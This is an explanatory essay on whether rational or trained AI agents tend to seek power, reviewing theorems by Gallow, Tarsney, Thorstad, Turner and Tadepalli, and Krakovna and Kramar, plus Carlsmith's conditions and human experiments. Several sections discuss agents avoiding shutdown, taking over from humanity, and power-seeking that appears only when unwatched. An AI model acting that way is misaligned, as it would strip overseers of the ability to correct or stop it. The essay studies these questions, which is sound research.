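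*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the idea that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, on the grounds that an agent that has abandoned a goal isn't neglecting the means to any goal it still has. This is a good objection if rationality requires only that agents take the means to whatever goals they have at the time. It has less force against Sia, who evaluates a change to her goals before it happens, using the desires she has then.

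Sia is also biased towards choices that allow more choices later, which comes closest to a bias towards power. Suppose she can take only one of five prizes, each available on a different day. If her preferences among them are random, her favourite is equally likely to come on any day, so she will turn down the first day's prize four times out of five. Philosophers disagree about whether an ideally rational agent follows its original plan or makes a new decision at each stage, but Gallow finds the bias in both cases.

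However, an option that leaves an agent more choices later may not be the safer one. Suppose an agent, Sia, can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of dying, and that she faces the same decision again each time she survives. Most of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette. If she is equally likely to adopt any of them, she will probably play.

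Gallow warns that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do it. If asked to pick a number between one and a billion, he would be more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he almost certainly wouldn't pick either. It is also unclear whether the biases make Sia more or less likely to wipe out humanity. The result of an attack would depend on how people responded, which leaves a lot to chance, and a world without people might give Sia fewer choices.

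### Orderly goals

The result about pairs of options is less reassuring than it looks. A reader of Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* argued that most agents with random goals would start by gathering resources or improving their technology, because this would give them more control later. Gallow replied that his result also holds for any two complete plans, and that two biases oppose each other in such cases. More plans may begin with a step that leads to power, but those plans are also less predictable, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that, for any two complete plans, each could be equally likely to be the better one even if nearly all of the best plans began with the same step, such as improving the agent's technology.

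Neither of Gallow's biases captures the ordinary reason for wanting better technology, which is that it lets an agent get further towards whatever it is aiming at. Suppose an agent has ten turns to move a marker along a line, starting from 0. On each turn it can move the marker one unit left, move it one unit right or leave it where it is. On the first turn only, it can instead upgrade its motor, after which every move is ten units long. We can draw its goal at random in two ways:

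- The agent wants the marker to finish as close as possible to a randomly chosen whole number between −100 and 100. Upgrading is the best first move for 170 of the 201 possible targets.
- The agent has a separate random preference about every complete sequence of moves. It upgrades only a quarter of the time, because a quarter of the sequences begin that way.

Gallow's third condition excludes goals of the first kind. An agent that wants the marker at 60 will also be fairly happy with 59, so we can infer a lot about its number for one outcome from its number for another. A second reader of the draft objected that real desires will strongly violate the condition for this reason. Gallow defended his way of sampling desires as the most natural he could think of, and asked a critic what distribution to use instead.

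Anyone who claims that "most" goals favour power must have some way of counting goals in mind, so it is fair to ask about it. Gallow gives good reason to doubt that we can predict catastrophe just from knowing that an agent is ideally rational, if we know nothing about its goals. We can learn much less from his results about ideally rational agents with orderly goals, and most of the goals that people worry about, including making paperclips, are orderly.

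### When we can rank options by power

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about how random desires are distributed. He allows any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, gives complete indifference zero probability and rules out no other pattern of desires. In his model, a position is powerful if it lets the agent choose from a wide range of prospects, which he calls lotteries.

Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose position A than position B if A offers every lottery that B offers and some others as well. If A also improves on B in every direction, so that the agent can take any lottery from B and shift a little probability towards whatever it likes, the agent is practically certain to choose A. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Extra money, energy or computing power has roughly this effect, if it does help with every goal. Survival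 and free information also fit the model, with some idealisation, because an agent that survives can still do nothing and one that learns something can still ignore it.

Gallow might reply that it is unsurprising that an agent prefers more options when it can get them without giving anything up. Tarsney agrees that the proofs are elementary, but points out that they also show when an agent would give something up for power. The more serious limitation is that real choices nearly always involve tradeoffs. A politician gives up privacy, and a company that builds one factory can't spend the same money on another.

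To see what can go wrong, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to ¼, leaving each of the others at 1/12. The expected utility of each position depends on what the agent is like:

| Agent | Position A | Position B |
| --- | --- | --- |
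| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent chooses A to protect against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent chooses B for a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that we cannot rely on any complete ranking of positions, by power or by anything else, to predict in general which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. To predict that, we need to know something about the agent's goals, or at least about the process that produced them.

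An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Both agents in the table would want that. Tarsney concludes that it would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already had very good prospects without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. If future AI systems have to live among many rivals of similar strength, as even the most powerful people do today, he thinks convergence may not help much in predicting their behaviour.

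The exception for agents with good prospects could be large. Suppose an agent values complete success at 1 and a failed attempt to take power at 0. If not trying is worth 0.5, the agent should try whenever its chance of success is above 50%. If not trying is worth 0.95, its chance must be above 95%. Superintelligence matters here because it could raise the agent's chance of success.

An AI system's power also needn't come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping the others suggest. Each of them has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. An AI system whose goals conflicted with ours would be in that situation.

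### Where the goals come from

Thorstad uses his Dreamland problem to challenge the way Turner and colleagues count goals. He replaces the single shutdown state in their example with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave Dreamland, and it only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of both rooms. The theorem then implies that, for most goals, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room.

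If that were a sound prediction about real agents, we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. Thorstad finds it more plausible that a sophisticated agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same and treat them like shutdown. But then the number of options doesn't matter to the agent, so the fact that shutdown offers only one doesn't imply that the agent will avoid it.

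This is a strong objection to counting rearrangements of rewards, which treats every state as a separate thing that an agent might want. It weakens the informal argument less, because options help an agent only when they differ in ways it cares about. An agent that wants diamonds or a cure for malaria can get neither in Dreamland, so it will find Dreamland as useless as shutdown and will value influence over the outside world instead.

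Thorstad also doubts that we learn much about an agent by rearranging its values. Suppose it values shutdown at 3, the inner states of the left-hand room at 2 and those of the right-hand room at 1. It will shut down, though it would go right if we swapped the values of shutdown and one of the right-hand states. The swap should worry us only if the agent could easily have ended up with the other values, perhaps after slightly different training. Thorstad argues that we can't assume this about an agent with some ability to learn values and reasonably good training. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think it is mere luck that these values aren't reversed. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, he would prefer a crime under most rearrangements of his values, but the added options hardly make him more likely to commit one.

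Random draws of goals entered the debate because of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can go with any goal. The thesis doesn't imply that a superintelligent agent is equally likely to have any goal, though it may seem to. Gallow considers it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. Tarsney doesn't argue that real agents' goals would be close to random either. The second reader of Gallow's draft went further, claiming that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is to ask how often our actual training methods would produce them.

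Thorstad argues against power-seeking on the grounds that AI systems get their goals from training, not from a random draw, but this difference could also make power-seeking more likely. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for doing what people want done, so the resulting goals may resemble human goals, or at least concern the same world. Money and influence are often useful to someone who wants to cure a disease, win an election, build a railway or keep a family safe. Random draws include huge numbers of desires that no training process is likely to produce, such as a liking for one exact sequence of button presses, and power doesn't help with many of these.

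Training could also produce human scruples. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up its research, because the aim was to save lives and end suffering. This is some evidence that the model understands what people mean by such an instruction, but weaker evidence about what a far more powerful agent would do when it could act on its plans. An agent might also intrinsically dislike seeking power. Tarsney thinks that, if we know nothing about an agent, we should consider this no more likely than an intrinsic liking for power, but developers can try to train the dislike in.

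Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the suggestion that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They compare these systems to states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. Whether an ideally rational agent would take over depends on exactly how much it cares about us. If it gave human welfare enough weight, it would leave us in control however easy a takeover became. If it cared only slightly about us and far more about something that a takeover would secure, it would take over. It would not lose its nerve at the last moment, as a person with the same priorities might, because an ideally rational agent never acts against its own judgement.

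## Whether agents that choose imperfectly still tend toward power

No real agent always picks the best option it has. It may settle for something good enough, consider only a few possibilities or choose partly at random. Such failings don't rule out a tendency towards power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that a similar tendency appears in agents that choose carelessly, and even in agents that aim for the worst result they can get.

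Alexander Turner led the work on the 2021 theorem about optimal agents. In the later paper, he and Prasad Tadepalli traced the tendency toward power to a property they call retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if we can redirect it to other outcomes by changing a parameter, such as the agent's goal.

### Swapping the values of outcomes

The paper's main example comes from the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Let A be the set containing only death, and B the set containing the two fruits. Going right gives him more power because it leaves two outcomes open.

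Suppose the agent controlling Pac-Man values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, and always chooses the outcome it values most. It goes left, to its death. If we swap the value of death with that of either the cherry or the apple, it goes right and survives. The only other arrangement of the three values that ranks death highest also has two variants that lead to survival, so the agent goes right under four of the six possible arrangements.

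To state this generally, let θ be the parameter, and let p(A | θ) and p(B | θ) be the probabilities that the agent ends up with an outcome in A or in B. A permutation φ rearranges the entries of θ, for example by swapping two outcomes' values. In the simplest case, a procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every θ,

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ).

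There is also a stronger version with n permutations. Each of them must turn every arrangement that favours A into one that favours B, without leaving the range of parameters we allow, and no two of them may ever produce the same result. Turner and Tadepalli's central theorem is that, among the arrangements of any θ,

(number favouring B) ≥ n × (number favouring A).

The proof works by counting. Each arrangement that favours A yields n arrangements that favour B, without counting any of them twice. Arrangements that make A and B equally likely don't count for either side. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. The 2021 paper conjectured that if going right offered 500 times as many options as going left, it would be better for at least 500 times as many goals. Turner and Tadepalli proved this too.

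The parameter doesn't have to be a goal. Suppose a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6, goes left if the number is 1, and goes right otherwise. Changing the number from 1 to any of the other five makes it go right instead, so the procedure is retargetable even though it has no goals. A procedure that always goes left is not retargetable, because changing the parameter doesn't affect what it does.

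### Agents that choose badly

The theorem covers several models of imperfect choice:

- A Boltzmann-rational agent is more likely to pick better options but sometimes picks worse ones. Its probability of choosing an option with expected utility u is proportional to e^(u/T). The number T, known as the temperature, controls how noisy the choice is. If T is close to 0, the agent nearly always picks the best option, and if T is very large, it chooses almost at random.
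- A satisficer, in this paper, picks at random among all the options that reach a threshold.
- A quantilizer ranks its options and picks at random from the best fraction of them, such as the top 10%.
- A best-of-k agent draws k options at random and takes the best of those.

The paper works through the Pac-Man example for four kinds of agent. The table gives the probability that each agent ends up with a fruit for every way of assigning the values 10, 5 and 0. The minimiser picks whatever it values least.

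| Value of cherry, apple, death | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann, T = 1 | Satisficer, threshold 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |

The maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann-rational agent are more likely to choose a fruit than death in two thirds of the arrangements. The paper's caption gives the same fraction for the satisficer, but it is more likely to choose a fruit in only two of its six arrangements, and in the other four, fruit and death are equally likely. The theorem still holds, because no arrangement makes the satisficer more likely to choose death. We can also count the arrangements for an agent that draws two options at random, allowing repeats, and takes the better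 one. It chooses a fruit with probability 8/9 when death is its lowest-valued outcome, 6/9 when death is in the middle and 4/9 when death is its favourite, so it too is more likely to choose a fruit in four of the six arrangements.

Turner and Tadepalli also prove a more general result. If B contains n copies of A, and a procedure's choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, then at least n times as many goals favour B as favour A. The result applies, for example, to an agent that picks the plan with expected utility closest to 7. So making an agent optimise less hard won't by itself remove the tendency if the agent still chooses only by comparing expected utilities.

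Many real agents do take account of what the options are, or at least of which ones come to mind first. Herbert Simon's original satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds. If it searches in random order, it behaves like the satisficer in the table. But suppose it always considers going left first. With the same threshold of 3, it will go left whenever death is worth 5 or 10, as it is in four of the six arrangements. The theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because its search order favours death whatever the values are. Similarly, a courier agent that always considered its usual routes first would seek access to the firm's purchasing account only when those routes weren't good enough.

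Turner and Tadepalli's result about quantilizers similarly depends heavily on treating unusual plans as no less likely than ordinary ones. Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers, rank options drawn from some base distribution and pick at random from the best of them. Turner and Tadepalli assume that every option is equally likely in that distribution, but a designer could instead base it on what people would typically do. If people would choose a power-seizing plan one time in 1,000, an agent that sampled from the best tenth of this distribution would choose such a plan at most one time in 100.

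### Two doors

The Pac-Man table doesn't show how much each kind of imperfection weakens an agent's tendency to favor choices that leave it more options, but a made-up example can give us some idea. Door A leads to one outcome and door B leads to nine. The values of the ten outcomes are independent random draws from the same distribution, and an ideal agent can examine all of them before it picks a door.

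| Agent | How often it prefers B |
| --- | --- |
| Examines all ten outcomes and takes the best | 90% |
| Examines the outcome behind A and only three behind B | 75% |
| Picks a door at random half the time and chooses ideally otherwise | 70% |
| Knows that it will choose blindly once inside | 50% |

The ideal agent prefers B unless the best of the ten outcomes is the one behind A, so it prefers B with probability 90%. An agent that examines only k of the outcomes behind B compares k + 1 outcomes, including the one behind A, so it prefers B with probability k/(k + 1). This is 50% for one outcome, 67% for two and 75% for three. The agent gets most of the benefit of its options from the first few it examines. The agent that picks at random half the time chooses B in half of those cases and in 90% of the rest, so it chooses B with probability ½ × 50% + ½ × 90% = 70%.

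The agent in the last row knows the value of every outcome, but it also knows that after entering B it will take one of the nine outcomes there at random. B is therefore worth only the average of nine values to this agent. If the values are symmetrically distributed, that average is equally likely to be above or below the single value behind A. Similarly, a student who knows she will pick her courses at random has little reason to prefer a university that offers more of them. The odds change if the distribution is lopsided. With an exponential distribution, where most values are low and a few are very high, the agent prefers B 61% of the time.

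Limited search therefore leaves much of the tendency toward power in place, but the tendency disappears if the agent expects to choose at random later. An agent may also fall between these cases. Suppose it expects to take the best outcome behind B with probability f, and a random one otherwise. If the values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, it prefers B with probability 0.5 + 0.4f, which is 70% at f = ½. Tarsney's theorems about power don't cover such agents, because he values a position on the assumption that the agent will keep maximising expected utility after reaching it.

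An agent's later random choices reduce its preference for B only if it foresees them. If it wrongly expects to choose well, it will still prefer B 90% of the time, and then take a random outcome once there. An overconfident, disorganised agent could therefore seek power as hard as an ideal one, though it would gain less from it. People who seek promotion and then don't know what to do in the job may be an example.

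Gaining power usually requires giving something up, so it also matters how much an agent would give up for B. Suppose the values are again between 0 and 1, and the agent has to pick a door before it can examine anything. It expects 0.5 from A. It expects 0.9 from B if it will then examine all nine outcomes, 0.75 if it will examine three, and 0.5 if it will choose blindly. It would therefore give up as much as 0.4, 0.25 or nothing, respectively, for access to B. An agent with limited search will turn down some opportunities for power that an ideal agent would take, but only those that require a larger sacrifice.

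### Whether a random choice can be power-seeking

Suppose an agent goes to one of the ten outcomes at random, without considering their values. It ends up behind B 90% of the time, as often as the ideal agent does. Averaged over random values, the same is true of any procedure that distinguishes outcomes only by their values, because it is equally likely to select each one. Choosing more carefully doesn't make the agent more likely to go through B, but it does lead to better outcomes on average. If the values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the ideal agent's outcome is worth 0.91 on average and the random agent's is worth 0.5.

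Something similar happens to the Boltzmann-rational agent in the Pac-Man example as its choices become noisier. If we raise the temperature from 1 to 100, it gets a fruit about 65% of the time even when death is its favourite outcome. It is then more likely to get a fruit than to die under all six arrangements. The added noise makes the agent more likely to survive when it wants to die, because its preferences affect its choices less and there are more fruits than deaths among the outcomes.

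It's doubtful whether we should call this power-seeking. Going through B does fit the 2021 paper's definition, under which an action seeks power if it leads to states from which the agent could achieve more goals. But the random agent goes through B only because the outcome it has picked is there. Someone who flew to a randomly chosen city would probably change planes at a large airport, but we wouldn't say they were seeking out large airports. An agent that wanted more options would enter B before it knew which outcome it preferred, give something up for access, and look for another way in if it were blocked. The random agent has no reason to do any of this, and if B were blocked it could just pick again.

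This matters for predicting how an agent would respond to resistance, but it may matter less for the damage the agent could do. If nine tenths of the outcomes an agent could bring about required control of a country's electricity supply, and the agent chose an outcome at random and reliably achieved it, it would usually take control of the supply.

"Reliably" is important here. Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a randomly chosen destination is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. They give a related example from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. At the start, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose it will die unless it goes down the ladder. A procedure that can be redirected among outcomes will tend to go down, because most outcomes require staying alive. But a procedure that can be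 redirected only among first moves will tend to die, because four of the five moves are fatal. If survival required ten correct moves in a row, a player that chose each move at random would survive about once in ten million attempts.

So the random agent isn't entirely irrational. It lacks preferences, but it can work out how to reach a given outcome and follow through, which is a large part of means-end rationality. The other agents in the Pac-Man table also choose among final outcomes, and the example assumes that they reach whatever they choose. The results are strong evidence that an agent needn't be good at choosing between outcomes to tend towards power. They don't cover agents that are bad at finding or following a route to the outcome they chose. That weakness is a more serious obstacle for plans with many steps.

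### Learning agents

Turner and Tadepalli extend the analysis to agents that learn by trial and error. In the simplest case, the agent tries the five opening moves of Montezuma's Revenge a fixed number of times, records the rewards and then keeps to the move with the highest estimated reward. It may never have tried the best move, but at least four times as many reward settings still favour one of the other four moves as favour going down.

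Longer tasks are harder to analyse. The authors consider the screen after 1,000 steps, and note that far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room. Under most ways of valuing the screens, an agent that picks its favourite final screen will therefore leave the room. Many of these screens differ only in the score or the objects the player carries, so the Dreamland objection applies here too. Thorstad expects many of his criticisms of the 2021 theorem to also apply to its successors.

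For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the parameter is the reward function, which developers use to encourage some behaviour over others. The training process is retargetable if changing the rewards produces agents that bring about correspondingly different outcomes. DQN, an algorithm published in 2015, couldn't train an agent to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The agent never received the rewards in other rooms, so changing them couldn't redirect it there. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, is much better at finding distant rooms and remembering how to return to them. Suppose an agent can reach both a key in the first room and a sword further away, but has been trained to stay with the key because it earns more reward. If we swap the two rewards, training should produce an agent that fetches the sword.

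Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from being able to train agents for many different tasks. They predict that trained agents will tend to seek power in the real world once reinforcement learning reaches a certain level. In 2022 they thought agents weren't dangerous because they couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions. If they are right, weak agents are safe because they can't reach the outcomes that require power. We couldn't expect that protection to last, since developers are trying to make agents better at reaching such outcomes.

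"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" says its results are not concerning when the AI shares human interests, and don't apply when its decision-making isn't retargetable. Turner has suggested imitation learning, which trains a system to copy human behaviour, as an example of a method that we can't redirect simply by changing a utility function. A system that copies people seldom attempts anything its human examples never did. It may be less useful for tasks that no human can do, so developers have an incentive to add other kinds of training.

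### Turner's reservations

Turner has since criticized how he framed this work. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued against assuming that an agent trained with rewards will want rewards. When an agent receives a reward, training strengthens whatever computations led to it. If training has never reinforced thoughts about getting reward, the agent has no particular motive to seize a button that would give it a large reward, even though pressing the button would reinforce the habit of pressing it. He adds that if reward were guaranteed to become an agent's aim, our own learning process could force us to become drug addicts.

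If Turner is right, rearranging the rewards in a theorem isn't the same as rearranging a trained agent's goals. The 2022 paper acknowledges in a footnote that it uses "reward function" somewhat loosely to refer to those goals. Experiments would then be needed to find out whether a change in rewards leads to a matching change in behaviour. Researchers could train agents in a simulated environment, swap the rewards for two outcomes, train new agents and compare how the two groups behave.

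Turner also says he was wrong to defend the study of optimal policies against an earlier critic, who had argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computation. The critic thought such a policy would resemble a complete cheat sheet more than a skill, so we should not expect to learn much from it about capable but limited agents. Turner now considers optimal policies a distraction from alignment, and prefers the 2022 paper because it depends on them less.

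He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that make plans and compare them by consequences they care about, such as how many diamonds each plan would produce. For such an agent, the parameter really is a goal. So the results about imperfect choice apply most directly to agents that already reason about means and ends, and less clearly to systems made up of many trained habits.

Like Thorstad, Turner thinks it unrealistic to treat every rearrangement of a goal as a serious possibility. The theorem about n permutations can allow for this because it also holds for a restricted set of goals, as long as the swaps never produce a goal outside that set.

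### Trained agents in new situations

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, use this feature of the theorem to study agents whose goals come from training. They divide the possible states of the world into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. They define the training-compatible goal set as the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in the training states is optimal. If all we know is how the agent behaved in training, it could have any of these goals.

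In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent trying to reach the coin would have behaved the same way as one trying to reach the end. When the researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The result concerns an agent that enters a new state, where it can either shut down or do something else. It assumes that the agent can't return to any state it visited in training. Training therefore doesn't constrain how the agent values the states it can now reach, so swapping those values produces another goal compatible with training. If shutting down is best under one such goal, we can swap the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent could reach and then return to repeatedly. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying active, so shutting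 down is no longer best. If n such states are available and the agent cares enough about the future, we can make n such swaps. Leaving aside ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training then lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

The conclusion depends on how Krakovna and Kramar model shutdown. They assume that no state has a negative reward and that the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose that the agent can stay forever in its favourite of four states, that γ is 0.9, and that each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Staying in a state is then worth ten times its reward. The theorem guarantees that at least 80% of goals favour staying active, but the actual share here is 49,999 in 50,000. It would be 80% if the agent received the shutdown reward at every later step, as it does in the 2021 model. If the rewards were between −1 and 0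 instead, the agent would prefer to shut down about 82% of the time. An agent trained to finish its tasks quickly, with a small penalty for each step, would be closer to this last case.

Krakovna and Kramar list several other simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal, that goal is chosen at random from the goals compatible with its training, and the numbers of states and actions are finite. Tarsney similarly objects that the theorems in the reinforcement-learning literature assume goals that consist of rewards added up over time. Someone who wants to keep a promise, for instance, may not value the world in that way.

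Turner found the assumption that an agent learns a randomly chosen training-compatible goal the least plausible. He had studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. One training-compatible goal for this network is to value only the bottom-left square of every new maze. Turner had predicted that the network would sometimes go to the top-right corner and sometimes pursue the cheese, and it roughly did. Very few training-compatible goals would lead to that behaviour. Krakovna replied that the paper was meant to predict a tendency to avoid shutdown, not which goal an agent would learn. She also expected some power-seeking from an agent with the kinds of motivation Turner described. Turner agreed that the tendency follows from the paper's assumptions, but doubted that the assumptions were likely to hold.

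The maze result weakens the case for randomness, but the paper is still right that developers can't rule out bad goals just by observing good behaviour in training, because that behaviour is compatible with many goals. How much this matters depends on how much the new situation differs from training. An agent that has encountered many shutdown requests in training is not in the position Krakovna and Kramar describe, at least when it receives another ordinary request.

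Krakovna and Kramar also relax a different assumption from the one Turner and Tadepalli relaxed. Krakovna and Kramar's agent gets its goal from training, but it pursues that goal optimally even in a situation unlike any it has met before. A messy agent's rules of thumb may fail in such a situation, so the novelty that leaves its goals unconstrained could also make it less able to pursue them. The CoinRun agent kept its skills in a new situation where it did not pursue the intended goal. It still ran and jumped competently towards the end of the level, though only the coin's position had changed.

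## What abilities different kinds of power-seeking require

The theorems about retargetable agents assume that an agent can reach any outcome it chooses. A real agent has to find a way to reach the outcome and follow it through, and the abilities it needs depend on the kind of power it seeks. A ten-line script can keep a website running by restarting it after every crash, without understanding anything. Someone who wants to overthrow a government has to understand a great deal and may have to act on that understanding for years.

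### Planning, awareness and follow-through

In an essay that followed his 2021 report, Carlsmith sets out what an AI system would need in order to seek power in unintended and harmful ways as part of a plan for something else. Four of his conditions concern its agency:

1. It can search for plans, choose between them by some criterion and carry them out.
2. Planning of this kind drives its behaviour in the case at hand.
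3. Its behaviour is coherent enough over time for it to finish the plan it chose.
4. Its search includes a plan for gaining power. This requires a model of the world good enough to show how it could get the power and what the power would be useful for.

The system must also care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to get the power and use it. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task, extra computers might help, but it may not have time to hack into them. (Whether seeking power is then its best option depends on its alternatives and its chances of success.)

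The first condition is easy to meet. Carlsmith says in the 2021 report that a planner need not maximise expected utility, plan in all circumstances or keep the same objectives across situations. He counts AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as a planner, but he does not count a thermostat as one. An agent with cyclical preferences might still qualify, even though a clever dealer could drain it of money.

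A system can be capable of planning without using plans to choose its actions. For example, a language model may write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words based on what it predicts they will lead to. In that case the model isn't seeking power, even if the plan could bring power to the person who asked for it.

Carlsmith calls the world model strategic awareness. Roughly, a system has it if it can predict what would happen if it gained more computing power, or tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could, and if it uses that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. But many kinds of power require less than full strategic awareness. A courier agent that wants access to its firm's purchasing account needs to know about the account and about hiring vans, but it doesn't need to know anything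 about politics.

Even a well-informed agent may not think of a plan that would serve it. Carlsmith compares two people who have never considered stealing. One would reject the idea at once. The other is a sociopath who would profit from robbing his elderly neighbour and would feel no guilt. Only the sociopath is making a mistake by his own standards. An AI system like him would be safe because of a failure of rationality, as the conjecture about power-seeking suggests.

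Carlsmith thinks training might produce an AI that plans ahead but never considers seeking power, since developers will penalise visible attempts to gain power and may also discourage thoughts about it. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and wrongly favours one town. It plans ahead to keep that town supplied, but never considers plans that would increase its own power. He doubts that we could easily rely on this, because the system would have to overlook useful plans in one situation after another, despite knowing everything it needed to find them.

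The remaining condition is coherence in carrying out a plan, which people often lack. Carlsmith's example is someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. How much coherence an agent needs depends on the plan. Copying a password takes a moment, so an agent whose priorities change every hour could do it, but the same agent could not work its way up an organisation.

### Power without a plan

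These conditions describe agents that seek power as a means. An agent that wants power for its own sake doesn't have to work out what it would be useful for, and some people do seem to want it for its own sake. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) reports an online experiment with 1,800 people in six countries. Each participant first chose between ways of dividing money between two strangers, until the researchers had found two divisions that the participant liked equally. The participant could then pay to choose between those two divisions for a new pair of strangers, or leave the choice to somebody else. Since participants liked both divisions equally, they had no practical reason to pay.

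For 1,514 people, the researchers could identify two equally attractive divisions. Of these people, 41.4% paid to keep the choice, 39.8% would pay nothing either way, and 18.8% paid to avoid having to choose. Those who paid to keep the choice gave up 8.2% of their endowment on average. *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2019), an earlier laboratory study, found that about 28% of participants would give up more than a tenth of their potential earnings to set another person's pay, but would pay nothing to bring about the same result without the power to choose it.

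This liking for power almost vanished when Pikulina and Tergiman replaced the other person with a charity, or when paying only meant that a computer would set the other person's pay at random. Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, also found that most of their participants valued the right to decide because they disliked interference, not because they enjoyed power over others. That explanation fits the six-country experiment less well, since nobody there could interfere with the participant's earnings, but it may fit ordinary life better. An AI system that disliked interference might resist human control without wanting to control humans.

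*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that if an agent repeatedly finds that more power goes with success at its tasks, it may start to value power for its own sake, a process the paper calls intrinsification. Carlsmith considers this a real possibility, but points out that the usual argument, that power helps with many goals, isn't enough to support it. We would also have to show that training tends to produce a desire for power itself.

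An agent can want power without knowing how to get it. The participants in these experiments only had to choose an option on a screen, whereas someone who wants to run a company for the sake of running it still has to get the job. The desire does give an agent a reason to keep looking for opportunities, even when the power would serve no further purpose.

Status is a related case, since people who have it can often get others to do things. The review *Is the desire for status a fundamental human motive?* (2015) defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people receive, and distinguishes it from power. It found that well-being, self-esteem and health all appear to depend on status, and that status matters to people across cultures, ages and personalities. People can pursue status without an accurate picture of themselves. According to *Climbing the Dark Ladder*,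 a study of dark personality traits, grandiose narcissists report a stronger desire for power and status than other people do, expect to achieve high status, and seek out leadership roles.

Rewards can also produce habits of acquiring things. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Nobody rewarded either team for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers learned to climb over with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside their room, though they had no use for it. Carlsmith, who describes the experiment, says it isn't clear how much planning to attribute to these agents. Rewards could have reinforced taking the ramp because it worked, whether or not any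 agent foresaw why it would.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that developers could accidentally reinforce power-seeking, because it often leads to results they reward. Training might then favour discreet forms of power-seeking, or forms that appear only when nobody is watching closely.

Power-seeking by imitation requires even less connection between the behaviour and a goal. People ask for larger budgets, keep money in reserve and make themselves hard to replace, and they write about it. A system trained to continue human writing could produce an ambitious manager's next move because such a manager would make it. It would also copy human hesitation and scruples.

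Natural selection can produce hoarding in animals that don't know what the hoard is for. A young squirrel buries nuts in its first autumn, before it has seen a winter. Its ancestors survived partly because they did the same. Carlsmith notes that pathogens and computer viruses are optimised to copy themselves and spread, though they lack the kind of agency he is concerned with.

Something similar can happen among firms. Suppose that, of a hundred firms of equal size, half reinvest their profits and grow by 10% a year, while the other half pay their profits out and stay the same size. After 30 years, the firms that reinvest will have about 95% of the total business. This would happen even if every manager had simply inherited the policy from their predecessor.

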